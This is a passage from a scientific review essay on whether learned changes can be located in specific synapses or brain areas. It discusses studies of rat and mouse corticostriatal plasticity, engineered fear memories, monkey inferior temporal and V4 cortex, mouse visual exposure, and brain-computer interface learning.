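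The rats that rested and the rats that kept training all had their cortex mapped three weeks after reaching that level, so the passage of time alone can't explain why the area shrank. Across all the rats, those that more often stopped before the light flashed had a smaller area for the tone (a correlation of −0.58). Elias and colleagues conclude that the change in strategy caused the loss. They consider explanations like Kilgard's, in which a more efficient local circuit takes over, incomplete at best.

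Their design can't separate strategy from practice. The rats in the last column had both the most training and the greatest change in strategy, so pooling the three groups produces a correlation even if strategy has no effect of its own. A further experiment in Elias's dissertation, *Associative Representational Plasticity in Primary Auditory Cortex* (2014), also complicates the account, because pressing until the light flashed was not enough by itself to enlarge the area. Elias concluded that the enlargement must be related to learning and not just to the way a rat behaves.

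Elias and colleagues avoid the usual term for the map's shrinkage, "renormalization", because it suggests that the cortex has returned to its earlier state. The map might look normal because another region is inhibiting neurons whose synapses are still altered, or because the cortex represents the tone by something other than its firing rate. In the first case, the compensating inhibition would hide the altered synapses from anyone who measured only the map.

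### Synapses that match the training

In *Selective corticostriatal plasticity during acquisition of an auditory discrimination task*, Xiong, Znamenskiy and Zador (2015) directly measured the synapses from the auditory cortex to the auditory striatum, part of a deeper structure that helps to select actions. Rats heard a rapid cloud of overlapping tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were low or high.

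The researchers used a virus to make neurons in the left auditory cortex sensitive to light. They then flashed light in the striatum to activate these neurons' axons there, and recorded the electrical response with an electrode. The early part of the response came from the axons themselves and the later part from their effect on striatal neurons. By scaling the later part to the earlier one, the researchers could estimate synaptic strength even if the light activated more axons on some days than on others. Because the light activated the axons directly, this measure, unlike a response to sound, does not depend on plasticity earlier in the auditory pathway.

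Eight rats learned to go right for low tones. In the left striatum, synapses at sites tuned to low frequencies strengthened by 30% on average, starting when the rats began to learn. Synapses at sites tuned to high frequencies did not change significantly. Each side of the brain mainly controls movement to the opposite side, so the strengthened synapses were those that could link a low tone to a rightward movement.

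Four other rats first learned a visual task that required the same movements, and learning it did not significantly change these synapses. When rats from this group then learned the auditory task, synapses at the same sites strengthened by 36%. Movement and reward were therefore not enough to cause the change.

In brain slices from 14 more rats, Xiong and colleagues measured synaptic strength at 8 to 16 points along the striatum's frequency map. Seven rats had learned to go right for low tones and seven to go left. Synaptic strength rose toward one end of the map in the first group and toward the other end in the second, so the direction of the gradient was enough to tell how each rat had been trained. The gradient was statistically significant in only six of the individual slices, but guessing would get all 14 rats right only about once in 16,000 attempts.

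This is unusually good evidence for detectability, because the change appears at particular synapses, depends on what the animal learned and develops along with its performance. It does not establish necessity. Other experiments found that silencing the auditory striatum or its cortical inputs impairs performance, but an animal may need a pathway to do the task even if learning changed a different one. Stimulating these inputs biases the rat's choices in a direction that depends on the frequency tuning of the stimulated site. Stronger synapses would plausibly have a similar effect, but stimulation doesn't test mimicry because it changed activity, not synaptic strength.

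A reward-modulated rule would explain the gradient well. In the left striatum, it would strengthen synapses that were active when the rat heard a low tone, went right and received water. Xiong and colleagues speculate that simple reinforcement rules like this are involved. But a supervised rule with a signal for the correct side would produce the same gradient. It is also unclear what the reward signal is, because the dopamine neurons that connect to this part of the striatum may not signal the difference between expected and actual reward, as dopamine neurons elsewhere are thought to do.

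### The same synapses after the task reverses

If these synapses determine which way the animal goes, reversing the task should reverse the gradient. Ghosh and Zador (2021), in *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal*, tested this in mice. They trained each mouse until it chose correctly in more than 80% of trials for four to six sessions in a row. Some mice then had to learn the opposite association to the same standard. Their performance first fell, often well below chance, then recovered. Learning the reversed task took about as many sessions as learning the original one (12.5 and 12.9 on average).

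In all 16 mice that had learned only one association, the gradient in a single brain slice matched the mouse's training. In 12 of the 14 mice whose association was later reversed, the gradient still matched the first association, although the mice now did the opposite. The researchers made these recordings without knowing how each mouse had been trained.

An experimenter who inferred the reversed mice's behaviour from the strengths of these synapses would therefore have been wrong about most of the mice, because the same pattern of strengths can accompany opposite behaviours. The new learning must have taken place somewhere the experiment did not measure. Similarly, the retrained licking network's first layer of weights stayed the same while its output changed.

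The result may be less absolute than it sounds, because Ghosh and Zador scaled the data from each slice so that the weakest site was 0 and the strongest was 1. Suppose that after the first training, low-frequency synapses have a strength of 1.3 and high-frequency synapses a strength of 1. If the low-frequency synapses weakened to 1.1 after the reversal, the scaled values would still be 1 and 0. The data show that the gradient kept its direction, but the reversal could have removed much of the original difference. Each mouse also provided only one slice, after its death, so Ghosh and Zador could not compare the same animal's synapses before and after the reversal.

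Even so, the result is hard to explain with a simple reward-modulated rule. After the reversal, a mouse that used to go right for low tones gets water for going right for high tones, so the rule should now strengthen high-frequency synapses in the left striatum. If the rule can only strengthen synapses, the gradient should flatten as the high-frequency synapses catch up. If it also weakens synapses whose action no longer earns water, the gradient should reverse. Something could have prevented further plasticity at these synapses, or another circuit could have learned first and eliminated the errors that drive the rule.

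Ghosh and Zador suggest several places where the new learning might have occurred. The striatum contains different types of neuron with different effects on movement, and the electrical response combines their inputs. If synapses onto one type strengthened while those onto another weakened, the total might hardly change. The learning might also have occurred at synapses from the thalamus, which sends sound signals to the auditory striatum, though most of these signals come from an area whose neurons are not well tuned to frequency. Or the reversal may depend on a circuit outside the auditory striatum.

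They favour a larger role for other areas, partly because recordings from behaving mice show that activity in the auditory striatum mostly reflects the sound and is only modestly influenced by the animal's choice. They now say their earlier model, in which these synapses convert sound into action, is incomplete. Measuring each cell type separately would be a good next step, since it could show that the model works without a new site of learning.

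Ghosh and Zador suggest that preserving the first pattern and using a different circuit for the reversed task would keep new learning from overwriting the old, which is one way to avoid the stability-plasticity dilemma. Similarly, when barn owls wear prisms that shift what they see, they learn a new alignment between sight and sound, but connections from an alignment they learned early in life persist even when those connections no longer affect behaviour.

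### Switching a fear memory off and on

None of these experiments altered particular synapses after learning to see whether the memory changed. *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (Nabavi, Fox and colleagues, 2014) did this with a memory of an electric shock. LTD and LTP stand for long-term depression and long-term potentiation.

In ordinary fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone just before a shock and later reacts to the tone with fear. Nabavi and colleagues replaced the tone with light. They made neurons in the auditory cortex and auditory thalamus sensitive to light and placed an optical fibre above the lateral amygdala, a region essential for this kind of learning. Flashing the light 10 times per second activated the auditory inputs to the lateral amygdala. The rats had already learned to press a lever for a reward, so the researchers could measure fear by how much less the rats pressed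 it while the light was on.

The light alone had no effect on lever pressing. After ten pairings of light and shock, the rats largely stopped pressing when the light came on, but rats that had received the light and shock at separate times did not. To see whether synapses had also changed, the researchers measured currents through AMPA and NMDA receptors in brain slices. The ratio of AMPA to NMDA current, which usually rises when a synapse strengthens, was 4.4 after paired training, 2.1 after unpaired training and 2.4 without training.

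They then tried to reverse the change. They gave 900 flashes at one per second to weaken the synapses, and five bursts of 100 flashes at 100 per second to strengthen them. They tested the rats a day after each treatment.

| Order of treatment | 12 trained rats | 4 untrained rats | 5 other untrained rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and shock: fear | Weakening: no fear | Strengthening: no fear |
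| 2 | Weakening: no fear | Strengthening: no fear | Light and shock: fear |
| 3 | Strengthening: fear | Light and shock: fear | Weakening: no fear |
| 4 | Weakening: no fear | Weakening: no fear | Strengthening: fear |
| 5 | Strengthening: fear | Strengthening: fear | |

The results from the trained rats pass the test of retrograde alteration, and the repeated switching makes damage or simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. The researchers did not measure synapses in these rats between treatments. In ten anaesthetised rats, however, the slow flashes reduced the response to 82% of baseline and the fast bursts raised it to 118%.

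The untrained rats failed the test of mimicry because the fast bursts did not make them afraid, although the same bursts restored fear in rats that had learned and then lost it. So the slow flashes could not have returned the trained rats to their original state. Rats that had never learned and rats whose memory had been switched off behaved alike in the lever-pressing test, but they responded differently to the bursts, so they must have differed in something the test could not detect. Similarly, Ger and Barak's networks had identical outputs but diverged during further training.

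Nabavi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The bursts may strengthen inputs to all sorts of amygdala neurons, while fear may require strengthening specific ones, probably those to neurons that the shock also activates. Or pairing may cause other changes that the slow flashes don't reverse. They conclude that strengthening the auditory inputs "may be necessary but not sufficient" for the memory.

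*Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear* (2025) supports the idea that the choice of neurons matters. Strengthening inputs that had been active in a neutral box did not make animals afraid of it. Amygdala neurons active in that box connected less strongly to a known fear centre, and more strongly to a region involved in reward, than neurons active when the box came with a shock. The researchers did create an artificial fear of a box when they also labelled neurons active during a shock, and they removed that fear with light flashing once per second. This comes much closer to mimicry, but the animals had to experience a real shock for the labelling, so only the link between shock and box was artificial.

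Nabavi and colleagues' evidence is also weaker for ordinary memories of sounds than for memories of light. They disabled the amygdala on one side of the brain, trained rats with a real tone and weakened the inputs on the other side immediately afterwards. The rats were later less afraid of the tone. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* (2021) instead weakened the inputs in mice the day after training. This greatly reduced fear of a tone for up to two weeks if the inputs had been primed beforehand, but had no effect in control mice that had learned normally. It also left fear of the training chamber intact, so it does not suppress fear in general. An ordinary tone memory may survive because it involves enough other inputs, or it may be easier to disrupt in the first minutes after learning.

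The experiment rules out some learning rules but does not identify the right one. Ten flashes per second did not change the synapses in the anaesthetised rats, and unpaired shocks did not raise the receptor ratio, so a rule that depends only on the activity of the inputs would be wrong. A Hebbian rule could explain the results if the shock makes amygdala neurons fire while the light activates their inputs. A rule in which the shock releases a chemical that allows active synapses to strengthen could also explain them. The slow flashes and fast bursts show that these synapses can both strengthen and weaken, but the experimenters imposed those patterns, which may not resemble what happens during learning.

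Rats can also lose their fear naturally, when the tone or light comes repeatedly without a shock. This is called *extinction*. Nabavi and colleagues gave extinguished rats the bursts that had restored fear after the slow flashes, but the fear did not return. Extinction therefore seems to work differently from simply weakening the same synapses. Other research suggests that it leaves the original memory in place while other brain regions inhibit the response. If so, slices from extinguished rats should still have the high receptor ratio of conditioned rats, even though the rats no longer show fear.

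## Visual cortex after training and after mere exposure

After an animal learns to tell two images apart, neurons in its visual cortex often respond to them more selectively. Most experiments on this effect record the neurons' activity but not their synapses, so the greater selectivity could come from changed connections in the recorded area or elsewhere, or from the animal having seen the images many times. Researchers have interpreted similar changes very differently, depending largely on which other brain areas they recorded and which animals they used for comparison.

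### Learning without a change in the sensory area

Law and Gold (2008) trained monkeys to judge the direction of a cloud of dots in which only some of the dots moved together, and to answer with an eye movement. Throughout training, Law and Gold recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to particular directions of motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP receives input from MT, and its activity builds up before an eye movement as the monkey decides. The monkeys became much better at the task. As they improved, LIP neurons responded more strongly to the motion, but MT neurons did not become more sensitive to it. MT thus resembled the hidden layer of the retrained licking network, which stayed the same while the output changed.

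Random fluctuations in MT neurons' activity did become better predictors of the monkeys' choices. This could reflect learning in MT itself, but it would also occur if the readout began to give more weight to the most informative MT neurons. A year later, Law and Gold showed that a model with a stable sensory layer and a reward-modulated readout could account for the monkeys' learning. So a stronger correlation between an area's activity and behaviour can result from plasticity further downstream. The change in LIP doesn't reveal the site of plasticity either, because LIP could have inherited it from another area.

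People may learn to recognise new objects in a similar way. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023) tested models that took a fixed representation of each image from an artificial network and learned through a single layer of connections. Some predicted human learning fairly accurately and were slow to learn the objects that people found difficult. So the course of human object learning does not, by itself, require any change in visual cortex, though it doesn't rule one out.

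### Trained and untrained monkeys

In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) looked for such a change in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Three monkeys learned to recognise eight objects, such as an elephant, a chair and a plane, in varying positions, sizes and orientations against unrelated backgrounds. In each trial, an image appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by two objects side by side, and the monkey touched the one it had just seen. The two monkeys with training records took 27,034 and 17,808 trials to learn the task. Three other monkeys had no training with the objects.

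The researchers then recorded from IT while all six monkeys passively looked at images of the eight objects that had not been part of the training. They compared 159 recording sites from each group.

| | Untrained monkeys | Trained monkeys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object selectivity of single sites (median) | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
| Clustering of images by object | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
| Object information available to a linear decoder (d′) | 2.70 | 3.31 | 22.8% |

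Selectivity is high when a site's response differs more between objects than between images of the same object. Clustering measures how closely the table of similarities between images resembles an ideal table in which only images of the same object are alike. The measure d′ describes how well a decoder or an animal can tell objects apart, and is 0 for pure guessing.

The monkeys' d′ rose by about 2.3 over training, from 0.50 to 2.82, whereas the decoder's d′ was only 0.6 higher in trained than in untrained monkeys. Sörensen and colleagues conclude that IT changes moderately and that most of the learning happens downstream.

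The paper also estimates how many sites a decoder needs to match the trained monkeys' performance. It gives 73 for the untrained group and 142 for the trained group, yet concludes that trained IT needs fewer sites. The two numbers are almost certainly swapped, because the decoder does better with trained sites and so should need fewer of them to reach the same level. If they are swapped, training cut the number of sites needed by about half.

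The gains of 0.6 and 2.3 are not directly comparable. The decoder learns the objects' names for both groups, so it provides a readout that an untrained monkey doesn't have and measures what a downstream area could learn to use. The decoder's advantage in trained monkeys also depends on the number of sites, and the brain can use far more than 159. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison. If 142 sites in untrained monkeys already carry enough information for expert performance, most of what those monkeys lack must be a suitable readout.

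A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared different animals rather than recording the same monkeys before and after training. Six monkeys can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a permutation test that treated each monkey as a single data point could not give a p-value below 0.05. Sörensen and colleagues report p-values from 0.002 to 0.041, so their test, which allows for differences between monkeys, must also draw on variation among recording sites. The direction of the effect was largely consistent across animals, especially for decoding. Recordings in the trained monkeys began six to eight months after training, so the change seems to last, but other experiences could also have affected IT in that time.

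Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, avoided the problem of individual differences by following two monkeys as they learned to classify blends of cats and dogs. The researchers recorded from two parts of IT at once, TEO and the later area TE. Over nine days in one monkey and five in the other, category information increased in TE but not in TEO, and the amount in TE correlated with the monkeys' performance.

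However, the responses to cats and dogs became more distinct mainly because the neurons responded more strongly to dog-like images. One monkey could earn a reward only on dog trials, and the other received a larger reward on dog trials to make up for a longer wait. The stronger response could partly reflect the expected reward rather than the category. Testing another pair of categories with the rewards reversed would show whether it did.

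The change in Sörensen and colleagues' monkeys also went beyond what they had been taught. Trained IT carried about 21% more information about an object's position and 50% more about its size, although the monkeys had to ignore both. An experimenter who saw only the increase in size information might think the monkeys had learned to judge size.

### Many models and one learning rule

To find out what could cause such a change, Sörensen and colleagues trained artificial networks on the monkeys' task. They started with 13 networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. In each, they found the layer that best predicted activity in untrained IT and worked out how many of its units carried as much information as one recording site. Two networks failed at this step. The other 11 then learned the eight objects from the 800 images used to train the monkeys.

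The researchers used three training strategies. The first gave the network a new output layer with random weights and adjusted all the weights together. The second fitted the output layer first and then adjusted the rest of the network. The third gave feedback only about the correct object and one wrong one, as in the monkeys' task. The researchers tried 20 combinations of settings for each network and strategy, which produced 660 trained models. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys.

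Among these 208 models, 80% matched the monkeys' change in selectivity, 61% matched the change in clustering and 36% matched the change in decodable information. All three changes matched in 59 models, and each training strategy produced a similar share of them. According to the paper's abstract, plasticity in the visual system follows "task optimization principles well-approximated by gradient descent".

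All three strategies, however, used stochastic gradient descent with an error signal that could reach every layer. They were three ways of applying one algorithm, although Sörensen and colleagues write that multiple learning algorithms could produce the observed changes. They did not test a Hebbian rule, feedback alignment or any other alternative to gradient descent. The results show that gradient descent can produce changes like those in IT, but they don't show that it explains those changes better than another rule would. The classifiers of Nayebi and colleagues could distinguish learning rules only because their training data included several.

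The other 149 models also learned by gradient descent and performed as well as the monkeys, but they failed to match at least one of the neural changes. Something other than the learning rule must therefore separate them from the 59 that matched them all. The starting network was one influence, since networks with shortcut connections between layers did better than older designs. Networks first trained on unlabeled photographs did about as well as those first trained on labeled ones, which surprised the researchers.

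A model matched if its change fell within the 95% confidence interval for the monkeys. That interval was wider for selectivity (an increase of roughly 28% to 100%) than for decodable information (roughly 15% to 30%). The wider interval was easier to match, which may partly explain why so many more models matched on selectivity.

The models' predictions about properties not used to select them are stronger evidence. The 59 successful models best predicted how much information about position and size would increase. All groups of models correctly predicted that information about an object's rotation would hardly change. The successful models are therefore useful descriptions of how IT changes, but a different rule that led to a similar end state would predict the same increases.

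Sörensen and colleagues treat gradient descent as a way to work out how a network should change to do a task well, so "well-approximated" means that IT changes about as much as the corresponding layer of a network optimised for the task. This similarity gives little information about how synapses in IT change. According to the McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain*, a news article about the study, most of the changes that allowed the models to learn occurred outside the layer that represents IT.

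The pattern of mistakes distinguished the training strategies better than the changes in IT did. Networks trained with feedback about only two objects tended to make mistakes on different images from the monkeys, even when their average performance was the same. This is odd, because that feedback was the most like what the monkeys received. Networks trained with either of the other strategies made mistakes much more like the monkeys'.

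### The same images without a reward

Training gives an animal rewards and corrections, but also weeks of looking at the images. To separate these influences, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues recorded from mice that saw the same images with and without a task (*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, 2025).

The mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors. In one experiment, the walls of one corridor showed sections of a photograph of leaves, and the walls of the other showed a pattern of circles. Mice in the task group could get water in only one of the corridors, and after about two weeks they licked in anticipation there. Another group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never received water in them. A control group saw only striped patterns, called gratings. The corridors moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough, so that all the mice had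 comparable visual experience.

The researchers used a microscope with a very wide field of view to record between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once in primary visual cortex (V1) and the higher visual areas around it. They counted a neuron as selective if its responses in the two corridors differed enough relative to their variability.

| | Images with water | Same images, no water | Gratings, no water |
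|---|---|---|---|
| More selective neurons in medial visual areas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clearer separation of two similar leaf corridors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward-prediction signal in anterior visual areas | Yes | No | Not reported |

The largest increase in selective neurons was in the medial areas, towards the midline of the brain, and it was similar with and without water. The proportion of selective neurons in V1 hardly changed.

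The researchers then added a corridor with a different section of the leaf photograph and no water. Mice in the task group licked there at first but learned to stop. Their neural responses to the two leaf corridors became more distinct. The same happened in mice that had never received water in either corridor and had no reason to treat the two differently.

Only the task group developed a signal that seemed to predict reward. In anterior visual areas, some neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water came. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped just as licking increased, so it didn't simply reflect licking.

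If Zhong and colleagues had recorded only from the task group, they would have seen selectivity increase as the mice learned and could easily have attributed the increase to reward. They suggest that many changes reported in earlier studies of task learning might have happened without the task.

The comparison shows that reward is not necessary for most of the change. A reward-dependent process could still have contributed in the task group, so the change may not have had the same cause in both groups. The main comparison included only four task mice and nine unrewarded mice, so a modest effect of reward could have gone undetected. The results also don't identify the learning rule, because Zhong and colleagues did not measure synapses, which they suggest for future work.

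They also tested whether exposure to the images helps later learning. Eleven new mice ran through corridors with natural textures for ten days without rewards, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no such experience. All of them then learned to find water in one of two textured corridors. The mice that had already seen the natural textures could tell the corridors apart on the first day that they had to lick for water, while the others could not. After five days, all three groups did well.

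Exposure had therefore changed something that became apparent only with further learning, as in Ger and Barak's simulations. The researchers did not record neurons in these mice, so they could not check whether the medial areas had changed or whether mice with larger changes learned faster. Silencing the medial areas during exposure would test their role more directly.

Mice also learn about sounds faster after hearing them passively. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (Schmid, Haziq and colleagues, 2024), mice had to judge whether a sound rose or fell in pitch. Some also heard about 3,600 sounds a day in their home cages, either before training or between training sessions. Both schedules made learning faster, although the main comparison included only the faster learners in each group. In simulations, exposure before training did not help a network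 with a single layer of connections. The networks that best explained the mice's behaviour used an unsupervised rule in early layers and a supervised rule in later ones. In this study, the effect of exposure on later learning helped to narrow down the possible networks without neural recordings.

Reward seems to matter for some changes in visual cortex. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), mice saw the same grating repeatedly in a virtual corridor for five days. The proportion of V1 neurons that preferred this grating increased when the mice earned rewards or received them at random places, but not when they received none. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who found the largest changes outside V1 and used more complex images. A mouse could not learn from random rewards which response was correct, so reward might have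 made V1 more plastic in general while the mouse looked at the grating.

### Exposure in the monkey experiment

Sörensen and colleagues did not give their trained and untrained monkeys the same visual experience, so the two groups differed in what they had seen as well as in what they had been rewarded for. Two of the untrained monkeys saw roughly 2,000 to 8,000 image presentations a day over 65 and 68 days of recording, but the third was recorded on only three days.

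Sörensen and colleagues also ran a control with ten objects that had not been part of the training. One trained monkey and a newly recruited untrained monkey looked at these objects and the original eight. Decodable information was 48% higher in the trained monkey for the original objects, but only 12% higher for the new ones, which was not statistically significant. Training therefore does not seem to have improved the representation of objects in general. But this test can't separate the effects of reward and exposure, because the trained monkey had neither learned about the new objects nor spent weeks looking at them. They say that the role of passive exposure remains open.

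In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) show that exposure can both improve and impair recognition. They tested how well people could tell faces apart at different sizes. Between tests, participants saw pairs of images in quick succession. Normal pairs showed the same face at two sizes, as when a person walks towards the viewer. In swapped pairs, the face changed along with the size.

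Participants became better at telling the exposed faces apart at the larger size after seeing normal pairs, and worse after seeing swapped pairs. Their performance changed little or not at all for other faces or for the size that the pairs did not include. When participants saw normal pairs and then swapped ones, their performance rose and then fell.

Jia and colleagues predicted these effects with a rule based on earlier recordings from monkey IT. The rule makes a neuron's response to the leading image in a pair more like its response to the image that follows:

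Δr(leading) = α[r(following) − r(leading)],

where r is the neuron's response and α is the plasticity rate. For example, suppose a neuron's response is 20 for a medium-sized face A, 12 for a large face A and 10 for a medium-sized face B, and let α be 0.1. If the medium face A follows the large one, the response to the large face A rises to 12.8. If the medium face B follows it instead, the response falls to 11.8. Normal pairs therefore help the neuron to respond to face A at any size, while swapped pairs make the two faces harder to tell apart.

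The researchers applied this rule to a simulated IT population with 260 recording sites. They set the plasticity rate to match the earlier monkey data and trained decoders to perform as well as people did before exposure. They then froze the decoders so only the representation could change. Although the model wasn't fitted to the new human data, it predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes in people's performance quite well, slightly overestimating them after the longest exposure. With a plasticity rate four times higher or lower, the predictions were clearly wrong.

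In Law and Gold's account of motion learning, the representation is stable and the readout changes, while in this model the reverse is true. Either can explain a change in performance. The model's good quantitative fit favours a change in representation for the face experiment, but the model also assumes that IT cortex is similar in humans and monkeys and changes at the same rate in both. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such assumptions could cancel out. They also call their rule descriptive because it specifies how IT responses change but not which synapses cause the change. The plasticity could be earlier in the visual system.

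*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (2023) proposes a possible rule for how synapses change. In simulations, the rule reproduced related changes in monkey IT, where neurons became less selective after one object repeatedly replaced another while the monkey moved its eyes. The rule needs no labels, so it is a plausible alternative to the supervised training in Sörensen and colleagues' models.

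Animals exposed to objects without labels are sometimes still rewarded. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (2014), a review, points out that monkeys in some of the early experiments on IT received rewards for looking at the objects. One later experiment found that the size and timing of rewards made no difference to learning, but it did not show that monkeys could learn without rewards. Zhong and colleagues' study provides better evidence of learning without reward, because its unrewarded mice received no water in the corridors.

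The rule from Jia and colleagues could also explain the difference between trained and untrained monkeys. In the training task, a standard view of the same object appeared right after each image, next to one other object. The monkey then had to touch the matching object, so it probably looked from one view of an object to another thousands of times. During passive viewing, images came in random order, so consecutive images usually showed different objects. Under this rule, training would make responses to different views of the same object more alike, while passive viewing would make responses to different objects more alike. Both effects would leave IT more selective in trained monkeys than in untrained ones, even if reward and error played no part.

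This explanation is speculative. The trained monkeys also saw the random sequences, and the short blank between passive images may have weakened any association. Researchers could test the explanation by showing another group of monkeys the training images in the same order a trained monkey saw them, rewarding them only for keeping their eyes on the screen. If their IT changed as much as the trained monkeys' did, the change would not be evidence that IT learns from errors in the task. Researchers could also train the artificial networks on the same sequences with a rule that uses no labels and see whether the networks match the monkeys equally well.

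### Changes that arrive from higher areas

The visual cortex also receives feedback from areas further along the path to behaviour. A visual area's response can therefore change because a later area has learned.

In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the timing of responses to look for this in V4, an area between V1 and IT. Two monkeys practised finding a line of aligned bars hidden among randomly oriented ones. They improved over 15 days, but when the researchers rotated the line by 90 degrees, the monkeys' accuracy fell back to about its starting level. Researchers have often suspected that such specific learning involves neurons in early visual areas, because many of them respond best to a particular orientation.

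The first part of the V4 response, up to 95 milliseconds after the image appeared, was stable throughout training. Only the later part changed, gradually becoming stronger for the hidden line than for random bars. This difference largely disappeared after the rotation and returned as the monkeys learned the new orientation.

The change also occurred in neurons that did not prefer the trained orientation. In one monkey, d′ rose by about 60% at sites that preferred orientations close to the line's and by 55% at sites that preferred other orientations, not a significant difference. Most sites in the other monkey had little orientation preference, but they improved too. Guo and colleagues propose that learning strengthens the representation of the line in a higher area, which then sends feedback to many kinds of V4 neuron. In their account, the learning stays specific because only the trained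 orientation activates the strengthened representation.

This explanation fits the data well, but timing alone can't prove it, because the late response also includes signals that circulate within V4 and signals that arrive late from earlier areas. Guo and colleagues argue that local learning should have affected mainly the neurons that prefer the trained orientation. That is true of the simplest kind of local learning, but stronger connections between V4 neurons with different preferences could spread the effect to other neurons. Better-directed attention is another possibility, and Guo and colleagues accept that it may be part of the feedback. The learned change began around 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, earlier than the usual estimate of 170 milliseconds for attention in V4, but some studies have found earlier effects of attention.

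Feedback could also explain some conflicting results from V1. After monkeys learned to discriminate orientations, one study found that some V1 neurons responded to a narrower range of orientations, while another found weaker responses to the trained orientation. *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex* (Moldakarimov, Bazhenov and Sejnowski, 2014) presents a model that produces both effects. In the model, training strengthens connections from V1 to the next area, V2, and from V2 back to V1, but not those among V1 neurons. The feedback increases both excitation and inhibition in V1, which makes its neurons harder to activate. Neurons that prefer the trained orientation then respond less, while those that prefer other orientations respond more selectively. The two studies may have recorded different neurons.

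The plasticity in this model is hard to place either inside or outside V1, because the strengthened feedback connections come from V2 but form synapses on V1 neurons. An experimenter who measured synapses in V1 would find a change, but would have to identify where the inputs came from to distinguish it from a change in V1's own circuitry.

Feedback could also have contributed to the changes that Sörensen and colleagues found in their monkeys. They averaged each IT response from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, so the average could combine an early response with later feedback. Comparing shorter time windows in the same recordings would show whether the trained monkeys' advantage was present from the start of the response. Passive viewing probably reduced task-related feedback but may not have removed it.

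Whether these changes reflect local plasticity or feedback may depend on the task. According to Guo and colleagues, some changes after simpler training, such as judging the orientation of a grating, persist under anaesthesia and probably reflect local plasticity. For hidden lines, there is evidence of feedback, since inactivating V4 nearly abolishes the late response to such lines in V1. After a monkey has learned the task, researchers could also inactivate a higher area that sends feedback to V4. If the learned part of the late V4 response disappeared while the early response remained, V4 would depend on feedback to express what the monkey had learned. To find out whether the learning was also stored in the higher area, researchers would have to block plasticity there during training.

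## Brain-computer interfaces and the site of learning in motor cortex

In the experiments on visual cortex, the researchers did not know how the animal's brain turned the recorded activity into a choice. In a *brain-computer interface* (BCI), a computer converts the activity of a group of recorded neurons into an outcome, such as the movement of a cursor, using a formula that the experimenter chooses. This formula corresponds to the readout W₂ in the licking network, and the experimenter keeps it fixed, so the animal can't learn by changing a readout weight, as the retrained licking network did. If the animal's control of the cursor improves, the activity of the recorded neurons must have changed.

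The experimenter can also calculate which activity patterns would succeed and change the formula so that the animal has to learn again. But the formula doesn't show whether learning changed the connections within motor cortex or the inputs it receives from upstream areas. And since the animal sees or feels the outcome, its neural activity affects its own input, as in the eye-movement reflex.

### Activity patterns that monkeys learn quickly

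Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The signals came from 85 to 91 electrodes in the primary motor cortex. Neurons there tend to rise and fall together in certain combinations, and each day the researchers identified the ten dimensions that best captured this shared variation. They called the space of patterns that these dimensions can form the *intrinsic manifold*. (It is a set of activity patterns, whereas the solution manifold is a set of weights.)

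Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate, while neuron 3 varies independently. The intrinsic manifold then contains every pattern of the form (a, a, b). At first, the cursor's speed is the sum of the firing rates of neurons 1 and 2. If the experimenter changes the formula to twice the rate of neuron 3, the monkey can still reach any speed with patterns it already produces. This is a within-manifold perturbation. In an outside-manifold perturbation, the new formula might be the rate of neuron 1 minus the rate of neuron 2, and the cursor won't move until the monkey learns to fire those two neurons at different rates.

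The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to learn each new formula. They regained good control after within-manifold perturbations (42 sessions) but mostly stayed impaired after outside-manifold ones (54 sessions). When the original formula returned, they were briefly worse at it, but only after within-manifold perturbations, a further sign that they had learned something in those sessions. The real perturbations were less extreme than those in the example. Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in individual neurons' tuning, so neither factor can explain the result. According to a news article from Pitt's Swanson School of Engineering, *A Pitt discovery about learning comes full circle*, a new publication has confirmed the finding in humans.

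Several of the same researchers later examined how activity changed in 48 within-manifold sessions with three monkeys. The monkeys produced almost the same set of patterns as before but used them for different movements. A pattern that a monkey had produced to move the cursor left might now move it up. The monkeys could have gained the best control by learning new patterns suited to the new formula. Their limited set of old patterns explained why they never fully regained their original speed.

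These limits apply to learning within an hour or two. In a summary that Bownds (2019) quotes, researchers report that monkeys practising with a BCI for several days began to produce new patterns, which let them control the cursor.

### Why preserved correlations suggested learning upstream

The connections among motor cortex neurons help determine which of them fire together. If learning had changed those connections, the correlations between neurons would probably have changed too, along with the set of patterns the monkeys could produce. Both stayed much the same, so the researchers thought changed inputs to the motor cortex were the more likely explanation, although they said they could not definitively rule out changes within it.

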